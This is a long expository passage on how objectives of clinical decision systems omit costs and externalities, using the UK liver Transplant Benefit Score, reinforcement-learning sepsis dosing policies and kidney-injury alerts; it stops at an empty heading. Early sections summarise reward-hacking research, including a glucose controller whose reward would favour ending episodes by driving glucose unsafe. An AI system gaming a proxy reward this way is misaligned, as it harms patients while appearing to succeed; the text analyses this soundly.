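# Externalities of Health Decision Systems and How to Find Them Before Deployment

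## How a decision system's objective leaves costs out

A decision system is software whose output chooses, recommends or prioritises an action for patients, whether or not a clinician confirms it. Hospitals and health programmes use these systems to recommend doses, alert staff to patients who are getting worse, and rank people for services that cannot reach everyone. Each system has an objective, the quantity its designers want it to maximise or minimise, such as deaths within ninety days or the share of the day a patient's blood glucose stays in a safe range.

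The decisions also have effects that the objective does not include. A nurse who answers a false alarm is away from other patients, and an antibiotic that cures one person can leave behind resistant bacteria that infect someone else. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside a decision. These costs are hard to see in health care because the person who bears them may never learn that a decision about someone else caused them.

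### Three kinds of decision system

The simplest kind of decision system is a risk score with an alert threshold. Software on a hospital ward combines a patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into an estimated chance of deterioration, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes the threshold. Developers commonly fit the score by minimising its prediction error on past patients and choose the threshold afterwards. With this approach, the objective measures prediction accuracy and omits the alerts' effects on the ward.

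Other systems make a sequence of decisions about one patient. A system's policy is the rule that maps what it knows about the patient to an action. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy from rewards, which are numerical scores that follow each action. The objective is the sum of those rewards. *GUIDE* (2026) describes such a policy for people with type 1 diabetes, who must decide through the day when to eat and when to inject insulin. Its reward is the sum of six terms. One scores the patient's predicted glucose at five-minute intervals over the next hour, four concern meals, insulin, sleep and stability, and the last discourages repeated interventions. The AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care, also uses reinforcement learning.

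An allocation rule divides a limited service among people who could all use it. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 patients on the national liver transplant list on 31 March 2025. When a liver from a brain-dead donor becomes available and no patient in a higher-priority category needs it, NHSBT ranks the adults on the list by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is M2 − M1, where M2 is a patient's estimated survival over the five years after receiving that liver and M1 is their estimated survival over five years on the waiting list.

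### Omitted costs and total welfare

An omitted cost is any harm or use of resources that a system's decisions cause and its objective does not count. It sometimes falls on the treated patient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) trained an insulin controller with a reward that is always negative, and more so when glucose is dangerous. Each additional step lowers the total, so under that reward alone the best-scoring policy would drive glucose to an unsafe level to end the simulated episode as fast as possible. The designers therefore added a large penalty for episodes that reach dangerous glucose levels. Without that penalty, the harm to the patient after the episode ends would be an omitted cost. It would not be an externality, because an externality is an omitted cost that falls on someone other than the patient the decision is about or the organisation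 making it, as when one patient's extra night in intensive care keeps another waiting in the emergency department.

Total welfare is the objective minus the costs it does not count. For a policy π,

W(π) = J(π) − C(π)

where J is the objective, stated so that more is better, and C is the sum of the omitted costs to the treated patient, to the organisation and to everyone else. The formula needs a common unit. It also assumes that J measures a real benefit. Many objectives rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters, such as spending in place of illness, and then the mismatch between proxy and outcome is a further source of loss.

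In this invented example, a ward alert can use policy A or policy B. Policy B has a lower threshold, so it catches more patients early but also leads to more unneeded tests and more demands on nurses. All figures are in days of healthy life per 1,000 patients, and the hospital itself bears none of the losses the objective omits.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: days gained by flagged patients | 100 | 120 |
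| Omitted cost to flagged patients | 10 | 20 |
| Omitted cost to other patients | 15 | 45 |
| Total welfare | 75 | 55 |

A developer who sees only the top row picks B, which leaves the ward 20 days worse off. In general, B scores better on the objective but is worse overall whenever 0 < J(B) − J(A) < C(B) − C(A). Omitted costs that are the same under both policies cancel, so a large cost that every candidate shares can be less of a problem than a small one that grows as the objective improves.

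Such reversals are possible for nearly any incomplete objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two objectives hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on one objective while lowering it on the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the objective leaves out only the kitchen, no plan can score higher on it than another plan and be worth less to the owner. If it also leaves out the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values those two rooms twice as much. They prove that over the full set of policies, including those that act partly at random, two objectives are always hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.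 The theorem doesn't show how often reversals happen. They also show that for any finite list of policies, some incomplete objectives are safe to use. A hospital usually compares only a handful of candidates, so it has more to gain from estimating the omitted costs of each than from looking for an objective that is safe in general.

The harm from leaving something out of an objective depends on how hard the system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L valued attributes, limited resources and an objective that includes fewer than L of them. In a hospital, the limited resources would be beds and staff hours. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any remaining amount could be given up for more of an attribute in the objective. They also give conditions under which total utility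 falls without limit. However, the result describes optimisation that never stops, and a score that developers fit once and then freeze is far from that case.

The same mechanism explains why a proxy can look sound until a system optimises it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied simulated blood glucose control, pandemic policy and traffic, along with the training of a language model. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true goal under ordinary behaviour. Optimising the proxy broke this correlation, and the resulting policy did worse on the true goal than the ordinary behaviour it replaced. A good correlation in past records is therefore weak evidence about a policy that will act differently from the clinicians who produced those records. They propose penalising a policy for straying far from the situations and actions that ordinary practice produces.

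### Four ways a cost drops out

Some costs go unrecorded, as when a hospital's files show that a nurse dismissed an alert but not whose care was delayed in the meantime. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites earlier work by Keith Morse and co-authors to support the point that machine learning in clinics has hidden costs that organisations find difficult to estimate in advance. A designer can still include an unmeasured cost in the objective. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies to recommend insulin and meals, and penalises frequent interventions because too many corrections burden the patient. The designer has to judge how large such a penalty should be, but leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to zero.

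An objective also leaves out effects that occur after its time horizon, the period over which it counts outcomes. The UK liver score counts nothing after the fifth year, so a patient who would live forty years with a new liver gets no credit for the last thirty-five. *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, attributes this limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. Where a late harm has an early cause, a designer can penalise the cause. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) penalises high insulin doses when they are given, because they can lead to insulin resistance later.

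A cost can also fall on people outside the data. A husband who gets up at night to answer his wife's glucose alarm does not appear in the data used to train the alarm policy. Following the patients for longer will not add him, so someone has to decide to include him in the study.

The last way costs get left out is harder to spot, because the data may be complete. Most models treat patients as independent, although patients share staff, beds and microbes. In the drug-dosing work just mentioned, the simulation's state consists of one patient's hidden bodily parameters, and the actions are that patient's insulin doses. This is reasonable for insulin. If the same design were used for antibiotics, a resistant infection in the next bed would appear unrelated to the first patient's treatment. The effect of treating or flagging one patient on another patient's outcome is called a spillover, and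 a model with no link between patients cannot represent it, however many records it learns from.

### Externalities in the computing literature

Computer scientists began to use the economists' term for optimising software with navigation and ride-hailing apps mainly in view. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, take externalities to be situations where a group's actions have "significant repercussions on agents outside of the group", and they list seven that are common in optimisation systems:

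- disregard for non-users and for the surroundings;
- disregard for some users in favour of "high-value" ones;
- experiments whose risks fall on users and surroundings;
- failure when a system built on data from one setting goes to work in another;
- errors that fall mostly on minorities;
- shortcuts that meet the stated goal by unintended means;
- mass data collection, which concentrates power in a few hands.

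The list includes harms that fall outside its own definition of an externality. A diagnostic model that errs more often for minority patients harms people it is supposed to serve, so the harm is an omitted cost but not strictly an externality. The distinction matters in practice because patients under treatment are at least in the hospital's records, while non-users may have no contact with the system. Overdorf and colleagues also argue against treating these harms as design accidents, because a provider may know about a cost and have no incentive to count it.

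Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put the idea into symbols. A provider picks settings θ for its system. U(θ) is the provider's utility, the value it gets from the system, and B(θ) is the social utility, the value to people and surroundings. Even a well-meaning provider has only an estimate of B. Let θ* be the settings it chooses with that estimate and θ° those it would choose if it knew B exactly. The externality is then

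ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

and it is harmful when ΔB is negative. For one class of smooth utility functions they show that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate, so that doubling a small error about quadruples the harm. This is a stricter yardstick than W, since it measures a system against the best one that full knowledge would allow. Nobody can compute that for a real hospital. Comparing W across the policies on the table asks for less.

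Kulynych and colleagues' main case is Waze, a navigation app that sends drivers through small towns when the highway is slow. They modelled the streets of Leonia, New Jersey, as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments. In the model, the app begins routing cars through town once highway traffic falls to about 31 miles per hour. If the town used speed bumps or lower limits to make each street take up to 75 per cent longer to drive, the app would not do so until highway traffic fell to about 19 miles per hour. These measures would slow residents' own driving too. Kulynych and colleagues favour such measures by people outside the system because those who suffer an externality know it best. That reasoning applies poorly to hospitals. Leonia's residents can see the cars, but a patient whose scan came two hours late has no way to know that a ranking program moved others ahead.

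Somebody must still decide which externalities are acceptable. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) separates quantifying externalities from negotiating the trade-offs they involve. He expects quantifying them to be difficult where the causal chain is long and indirect, or where nobody can read the program's logic. He argues that a human supervisor is enough for the negotiation when everyone shares the goal, as with an autopilot landing a plane. But when a system shifts risk from one group to another, such as from a car's passengers to pedestrians, the affected groups have to agree on who bears it. A clinician who confirms each recommendation is like the autopilot's supervisor. She can catch a wrong dose, but she has neither the information nor the authority to decide how much harm to patients in other wards is acceptable in treating her own.

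### Do clinicians not ignore these costs too?

Human decision makers also leave costs out. A doctor who keeps a patient in intensive care for one more night seldom works out who will wait for the bed. Rahwan notes that human experts already build trade-offs into their policies. For example, a regulator who sets a speed limit above zero accepts some accidents in exchange for travel. An omitted cost is therefore not enough reason to reject a system. If h is present practice, the system is an improvement when its gain on the objective, J(π) − J(h), is greater than the change in omitted costs, C(π) − C(h). C(h) is not zero, because present practice has omitted costs too.

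Using software changes how the costs left out of an objective add up. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues observe that algorithms tend to be much better than people at optimising a given objective, while people find it easier to take several objectives into account. They add that whether human or algorithmic biases are worse depends on the context. A doctor on a crowded ward may send a patient home a little earlier without being able to state the rule they used, whereas a program will do so only if a designer has included crowding in it.

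A uniform rule also prevents errors at different centres from partly cancelling out. The UK has seven liver transplant centres, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. Suppose, as an invented case, that each centre ranked its patients by its own judgement and misjudged the benefit to younger patients by an independent error of typical size σ. The average error across seven equally busy centres would be about σ/√7, or 0.38σ. Under a single national rule, the error would be σ for everyone, in the same direction, and moving to another centre would not help. In practice, doctors share training and guidelines, so their errors are not independent and the true difference is smaller. However, NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) requires all centres to use the same criteria in the interests of equity and justice, and it keeps a separate route for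 exceptional cases.

In 2018, the liver scheme replaced a regional arrangement that ranked patients by how ill they were, with the help of a simple formula. In simulations, ranking by benefit had led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new scheme has saved more lives than the old one. But younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant, and about equally likely to survive five years with one. The subtraction M2 − M1 therefore gives younger patients a lower score, although many would gain more over a lifetime.

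How much this has hurt younger patients is disputed. The *Financial Times* quoted a liver specialist who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other pathways. Some young patients therefore did score high enough, but without the number who waited, these figures cannot show that their chances were fair.

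A written rule has the advantage that outsiders can test it and its owners can correct it everywhere at once. Researchers found that the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received a liver through the score. A revision in 2022 addressed the fault for the whole country, which persuasion could not have done with seven centres each using their own judgement. The five-year limit has lasted longer. A patient group objected to it in 2015, before the scheme began, and ten years later PSC Support was still asking for more weight on the years beyond the fifth.

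## Drug dosing in intensive care

A dosing system, unlike the UK liver score, deals with one patient at a time, so most of the harms its objective omits fall on that patient, although some reach nurses, relatives and people waiting for a bed. The usual test case is sepsis, in which the body's unbalanced response to an infection damages its own organs. Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, note that more than 25 years of research had produced neither a reliable diagnostic test nor a direct treatment.

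In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and organs receive too little blood. While treating the infection, doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which refill the vessels, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which narrow them. But excess fluid collects in the lungs, and vessels that narrow too far can starve the fingers or the gut of blood. The right doses vary between patients and from hour to hour.

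### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in the United States, according to a later paper from the same team, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). The designers cut each record into four-hour blocks and used a clustering program to group blocks with similar vital signs and laboratory results into 750 states. The action in each block was one of 25 dose combinations, made from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.

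The program then counts what followed each action. Suppose, as an invented case, that patients in one state received a medium amount of fluid and a low dose of vasopressor in 200 blocks, and that 50 of those blocks led to a certain healthier state. The model puts the probability of that move at 25 per cent. The reward is zero until the record ends. It is then +100 if the patient survived to day 90 and −100 if not. The value of giving action a in state s is

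Q(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′, or the final reward if the record ends there. The computer starts with guesses for these values and updates them until they stop changing. The policy recommends the combination with the highest Q in each state.

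Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, report that the designers repeated this process with 500 different groupings of the data and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. The designers estimated that value from past records, using methods whose limits a later section covers.

If p is a patient's chance of survival and we ignore the discount, the expected reward is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. Each percentage point of survival therefore adds two points to the expected reward, and no other outcome affects it.

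A doctor's freedom to reject a recommendation is a weak safeguard against a gap in the reward. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a screen. Doses chosen after an AI suggestion differed from doses chosen without advice by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Explaining the suggestion made no substantial difference. The cases were simplified, and doctors might have resisted the advice more with real patients. Still, the result suggests that a policy's omissions can affect patients even when a doctor makes the final decision.

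### What a reward for survival leaves out

The AI Clinician's reward counts a harm only if the patient dies of it by day 90.

| Effect of treatment or illness | Who bears it | Does 90-day survival count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost blood flow to fingers or gut | Patient | Only if fatal by day 90 |
| Irregular heartbeat | Patient | Only if fatal by day 90 |
| Fluid overload | Patient | Only if fatal by day 90 |
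| Disability that lasts beyond day 90 | Patient and relatives | No |
| Nursing work | Hospital, and other patients when nurses are short | No |
| Care at home | Relatives | No |

The policy earns the same +100 for a patient who recovers fully, one who leaves hospital missing several fingers, and one who dies on day 91. The externalities in the table are the burden on relatives and the nursing time taken from other patients. Riachi and colleagues add that a reward with only two values cannot account for aims such as a shorter stay or cheaper treatment.

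Some evidence suggests that the AI Clinician overdoses patients more often than doctors do. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies on 725 patient records, using rules from expert practice to identify extreme doses. It classed 2.34 per cent of the AI Clinician's recommendations as overdoses, compared with 0.19 per cent of the doses doctors gave. The gap for underdoses was much smaller, at 0.53 per cent compared with 0.35 per cent. An objective that does not penalise side effects would be expected to produce this pattern, but the comparison does not show that the objective caused it, because a method learned from records can also go wrong where it has few examples. The AI Clinician's team later carried out a safety analysis and retrained the system, as the section on hazard analysis describes.

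### Short-term measurements as rewards

A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour blocks, and the computer has to work out from one result which of the 18 doses contributed to it. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that a robust patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one dies despite good treatment. Designers therefore often add rewards for measurements that change within hours, but these rewards introduce other errors.

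The most common choice of severity score for the reward is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which adds up points for failing organs. In the original 1996 score, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets one point for circulation. A patient on norepinephrine gets three points, or four if the dose is above 0.1 µg/kg/min. A doctor who starts norepinephrine for a patient with low blood pressure therefore raises the score by two or three points before the drug has had time to work. This is reasonable in a description of illness, since patients who need the drug are usually sicker, but SOFA was never meant to judge a dose. A reward equal to minus SOFA penalizes the policy for giving treatment. The drug's side effects could justify some penalty, but nobody chose the size of this one with them in mind.

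Riachi and colleagues describe a case in which a reward of this sort appears to have skewed a policy. In 2017, Raghu and co-authors trained a sepsis policy with penalties for high SOFA scores and for increases in them. The policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, and Raghu and co-authors suspected this was because they had too few severe cases. Gottesman and co-authors gave another explanation. Doctors had treated severe sepsis aggressively, and those patients had high scores whatever the doctors did, so aggressive treatment always appeared in the records alongside a poor reward. The records held no untreated severe cases from which the algorithm could have learned that doing less was worse.

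A designer can add short-term rewards without changing which policy is best, if they take a particular form. Let Φ(s) be any measure of how well a patient in state s is doing. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that a designer may add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. With γ = 1, three moves add (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂), which is Φ₃ − Φ₀. The starting value Φ₀ is fixed before the first dose. If the designer also gives Φ the same value at the end of every record, the total is the same whatever the doctor does. The extra rewards then guide learning and have no say in the result. Riachi and colleagues found that the intermediate rewards in the sepsis work they reviewed did not take this form, so those rewards could change the policy's aim as well as its speed of learning.

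Doctors had learned to distrust short-term targets before anyone trained a dosing policy this way. Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, and a Belgian trial in 2001 found fewer deaths among surgical patients whose doctors kept it in the normal range. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR investigators, 2009) then reported a larger trial, in which 6,104 patients were randomly assigned to a tight target of 4.5 to 6.0 millimoles per litre or a looser one of 10.0 or less. Tight control lowered glucose, but 27.5 per cent of those patients had died by day 90, compared with 24.9 per cent in the other group. Dangerously low glucose was also far more common, affecting 6.8 per cent of patients under tight control and 0.5 per cent under the looser target. A policy rewarded for normal glucose would have scored well even though more of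 its patients died.

The trial also bears on how long a reward should keep counting deaths. At day 28 the gap in death rates was only 1.5 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues use death as a reward, they prefer to stop counting at discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it controls, and that a penalty for a death 60 days after discharge could train it against stabilising and discharging patients. Later deaths are a noisier signal, but a reward that stops at discharge does not penalise a treatment that keeps patients alive until then and leads to their deaths a month later.

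### Rewards proposed in 2026

In several papers from 2026, researchers try to include more in the reward. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built simulated sepsis patients on which researchers can compare dosing policies. Xu and colleagues' method, medR, uses a language model to write the reward as computer code. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learned a reward from doctors' discharge summaries. Wu and colleagues trained a language model, SepsisAgent, to recommend doses.

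| Work | Reward | Costs it still omits |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Minus SOFA, minus a weight times vasopressor dose | Death as such, fluid overload, later disability, costs to others |
| Xu and colleagues | Change in a health score, minus a weight times treatment cost | Specific side effects, later death and disability, care by relatives |
| Tan and colleagues | Learned from a five-grade scale of survival and recovery | Disability that appears after discharge, nursing work, care by relatives |
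| Wu and colleagues | Survival, plus changes in SOFA and lactate, minus guideline violations | Side effects of doses within the guideline, later disability, costs to others |

MedGym's reward penalizes vasopressors twice, once in the penalty and once through the SOFA score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on treatment as well as on the patient's condition. The simulator tracks six measurements, but not blood pressure, which is the main reason for giving vasopressors. In the equations that give the simulator its structure, vasopressors raise lactate, a sign of poor blood supply, and reduce urine output, with no benefit. Fluids improve oxygen, lactate and urine output and do no harm. A neural network fitted to each patient's record corrects the equations and may add missing effects, but fluid overload would appear only if the network had learned it from that one patient's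 record. Wang and colleagues call MedGym a research benchmark and warn that observational records cannot prove how patients would respond to treatments they did not get.

In medR, the reward for each step is

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

where Φ is the health score, C(a) is the cost of the treatment given and λ is the weight on that cost. The first part has the form that Ng and co-authors showed to be harmless, but their proof concerns an addition to a reward that already expresses the true aim. Xu and colleagues removed the survival reward, so Φ became the aim itself. They also let the value of good physiology decay with time, to discourage needlessly long stays in intensive care. This is an indirect way of counting the patients who wait for a bed, and none of the other three rewards has an equivalent.

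Xu and colleagues report a large gain in estimated value on sepsis records. medR's policy scored −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on a reward for survival alone and −54.5 for the doctors. But another language model wrote the reward used for scoring. If both models' rewards omitted blood flow to the fingers, a policy that damages fingers would not score lower for it. The comparison shows that medR's policy scores well on the second model's reward, but not that it is better for patients.

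Tan and colleagues start from what doctors wrote about the patient's whole stay. A language model read each discharge summary and gave the stay a grade from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 are deaths, 3 is survival with severe unresolved problems, 4 is partial recovery and 5 is good recovery. On 150 summaries, the model agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The researchers then fitted a reward to pairs of stays. If Rᵢ is the sum of the rewards over stay i, the model takes the probability that stay i is better than stay j to be

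exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

and training adjusts the rewards until the better-graded stay usually has the higher sum. The result correlated more strongly than a survival-only reward with where patients went after discharge (0.59 against 0.41), and somewhat less strongly with death (−0.57 against −0.64). It therefore includes some of the recovery that a count of survivors leaves out.

However, the grades reflect value judgements. Grade 1 is for deaths after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline, and grade 2 is for deaths after a prolonged or largely irreversible one. This distinction makes sense for judging whether doctors missed something, but as a reward it can favour a slow death over a quick one, even though the slow death may be harder on the patient and family and occupies the bed for longer. Tan and colleagues also excluded intensive care stays of more than 21 days, where the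 burden on staff and relatives is probably greatest.

Tan and colleagues compared policies by measuring how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and relating that distance to patients' outcomes. Patients whose doses were closer to the new policy's needed less organ support and recovered from shock sooner. The new policy mostly recommends low doses for milder cases, so a large distance often means that the doctor gave a high dose, which doctors do when patients are doing badly. The analysis adjusts for age and several measures of initial severity, but it cannot adjust for what doctors saw at the bedside and did not record. Tan and colleagues present the results only as associations.

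### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

The most prominent recent study addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors can use when norepinephrine is not enough. Guidelines recommend adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches roughly 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a better rule. Their study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and used the rest to check it, according to a 2025 summary from ESICM, the European intensive-care society, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*.

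ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes the rule's aim as survival and haemodynamic stability, meaning a steady and adequate circulation. This aim is broader than the AI Clinician's, but a steadier circulation is also the drug's immediate effect. Neither aim accounts for lost blood flow to the fingers or gut in a patient who survives with good blood pressure.

The omission could matter because the rule recommends vasopressin so widely. Lesnick, who reviewed the study for other clinicians, reports that the rule recommended it for 87 per cent of patients, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. If doctors followed the rule, even a low rate of injury per patient would apply to nearly three times as many people. The rule also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for doctors.

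Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This 19 per cent reduction in odds corresponds to a smaller percentage reduction in the death rate. For example, if 30 per cent of the other patients died (an invented figure), the ratio would imply a death rate of about 26 per cent among those whose treatment matched, which is about 14 per cent lower.

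Randomised trials give reason to doubt a benefit of that size. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, cites pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). It describes the OVISS result as better than expected and advises caution. Two large trials, VASST and VANISH, found that vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine but not overall deaths, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. In VANISH, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, earlier than the learned rule would. That trial does not refute the rule, because it compared vasopressin with norepinephrine rather than early with late use. VASST also gives the rule some support, since patients with less severe shock had fewer deaths by day 90 on vasopressin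 (35.8 against 46.1 per cent), although the trial as a whole found no reduction in deaths.

The same doubt applies to the study's finding on very early use. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that outcomes were worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the rule advised, and presents this as a sign of a narrow treatment window. But doctors may have started earliest in patients who were getting worse fastest, which would produce the same pattern. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

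HospiMedica reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes the closest randomised test, which is of a simpler approach. Hospitals alternate between two fixed thresholds, with doctors adding vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold for an individual patient. The trial can show whether starting early helps on average, but not whether the learned rule achieves its purpose of picking the right moment for each patient.

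### Putting a price or a limit on side effects

A designer who knows of a side effect can subtract it from the reward. The penalised objective is

J(π) − λC(π)

where J is the expected reward under policy π, C is the rate of the side effect and λ is the number of points that one case costs. Total welfare W, in the previous section, assumed a common unit for benefits and harms. The weight λ supplies one.

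In this invented example, survival scores +100 and death −100. Policy A uses more vasopressor than policy B. It saves slightly more lives and causes more limb ischaemia, the loss of blood flow to fingers, toes or whole limbs.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 80% | 79.5% |
| Limb ischaemia | 6% | 2% |
| Expected reward, ischaemia ignored | 60 | 59 |
| Expected reward with λ = 10 | 59.4 | 58.8 |
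| Expected reward with λ = 25 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Expected reward with λ = 50 | 57 | 58 |

Policy A scores one point higher than policy B on survival, but its ischaemia rate is 0.04 higher, so the two tie when the ischaemia weight λ is 1/0.04, or 25. Above 25, B scores higher. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so at a weight of 25 one case of ischaemia counts as an eighth of a death. Per 1,000 patients, A saves five more lives and causes 40 more cases of ischaemia, which is the same ratio of one to eight.

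The example also suggests why a harm like this can go unnoticed for years. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, a trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to detect the difference in survival, but fewer than 400 in each to detect the difference in ischaemia, if ischaemia were recorded.

The alternative is to set a limit d on the rate of ischaemia and choose the policy that maximises J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. A limit of 3 per cent rules out policy A, so the hospital would choose B. If it could assign patients to the two policies at random, giving A to a quarter of them would bring ischaemia to exactly 3 per cent and the expected reward to 59.25. Allowing each further percentage point of ischaemia would then raise the expected reward by a quarter of a point, or 25 points per case. A limit therefore implies a weight for each case of ischaemia, even if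 the person who set it never considered one.

Common algorithms for constrained problems set the penalty weight λ by trial, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below it. Wang and colleagues tried one such algorithm in MedGym, with a safety measure that counts high lactate, low oxygen and excessive vasopressor. Their policies for patients in general still left lactate above its limit for about 11 per cent of simulated time, so training with a limit does not guarantee that a policy will stay within it at the bedside. A limit on the average can also conceal who is harmed. An average rate of 2 per cent could mean 20 per cent among the tenth of patients with poor circulation and none among the rest, so the limit has to apply to vulnerable groups separately.

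Neither method works without data. Tan and colleagues describe each patient by 48 variables, in line with earlier sepsis work, but none records the colour or warmth of the fingers, so a computer cannot learn from them which doses cause ischaemia. The designer can penalise the vasopressor dose instead, as MedGym does, but the dose is a proxy too. If the weight is too high, the policy will withhold the drug from patients who need it. The designer also has to decide how to penalise ischaemia in patients who then die, because adding the full weight to the −100 may count part of the same harm twice.

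### Who should set the weight?

In practice, the weight often comes from whoever builds the system. In medR, a language model writes the treatment cost into the code. Clinicians check its choice of measurements, and a formula then picks the reward whose three scores are closest to the best values. Tan and colleagues infer their weights from discharge summaries, which reflect the priorities of the doctors who wrote them. Neither method uses input from the people who would live with the injury.

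Patients in septic shock can seldom say what they would prefer, but survivors of intensive care and their relatives can. A hospital could ask a panel of them to settle on a range before anyone tells them which policy it favours. In the example, the range would be how many cases of ischaemia they would accept to prevent one death. If every answer is below eight, B is the better policy, and if every answer is above eight, A is. The panel has to agree on an exact figure only if its answers fall on both sides of eight. It would also need to know what a case involves, because limb ischaemia ranges from a finger that recovers within a day to an amputation, and these should not carry the same weight.

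Nurses and relatives need their own say where the burden falls on them. A former patient can judge how many fingers a patient would give up to stay alive, but not how much unpaid care a daughter should provide. The affected groups should negotiate that, as Rahwan describes.

An agreed weighting of injury against death is still an average, and it may not fit a particular patient. A violinist might accept a greater risk of death to protect her hands, while another patient might accept any injury to live. When two plausible weights lead to different doses, the system could show both doses and the difference in risk, leaving the choice to the doctor and the people who know the patient.

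## Alerts and clinicians' attention

An alert takes more of a nurse's or doctor's time away from other patients than a dosing recommendation does, even when the alert is correct. An alert has a score, a threshold, a message and an expected response. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a typical example at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood, which raises the level of creatinine, a waste product measured in routine blood tests. The score was the rise in creatinine, and the threshold was a rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours or a rise to 1.5 times the lowest level of the previous week. The message was a pop-up with a link to a list of tests, and it appeared when anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's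 record. The expected response was the weakest part, because training sessions explained how the alert worked but did not suggest what care to give.

### How many flagged patients per case?

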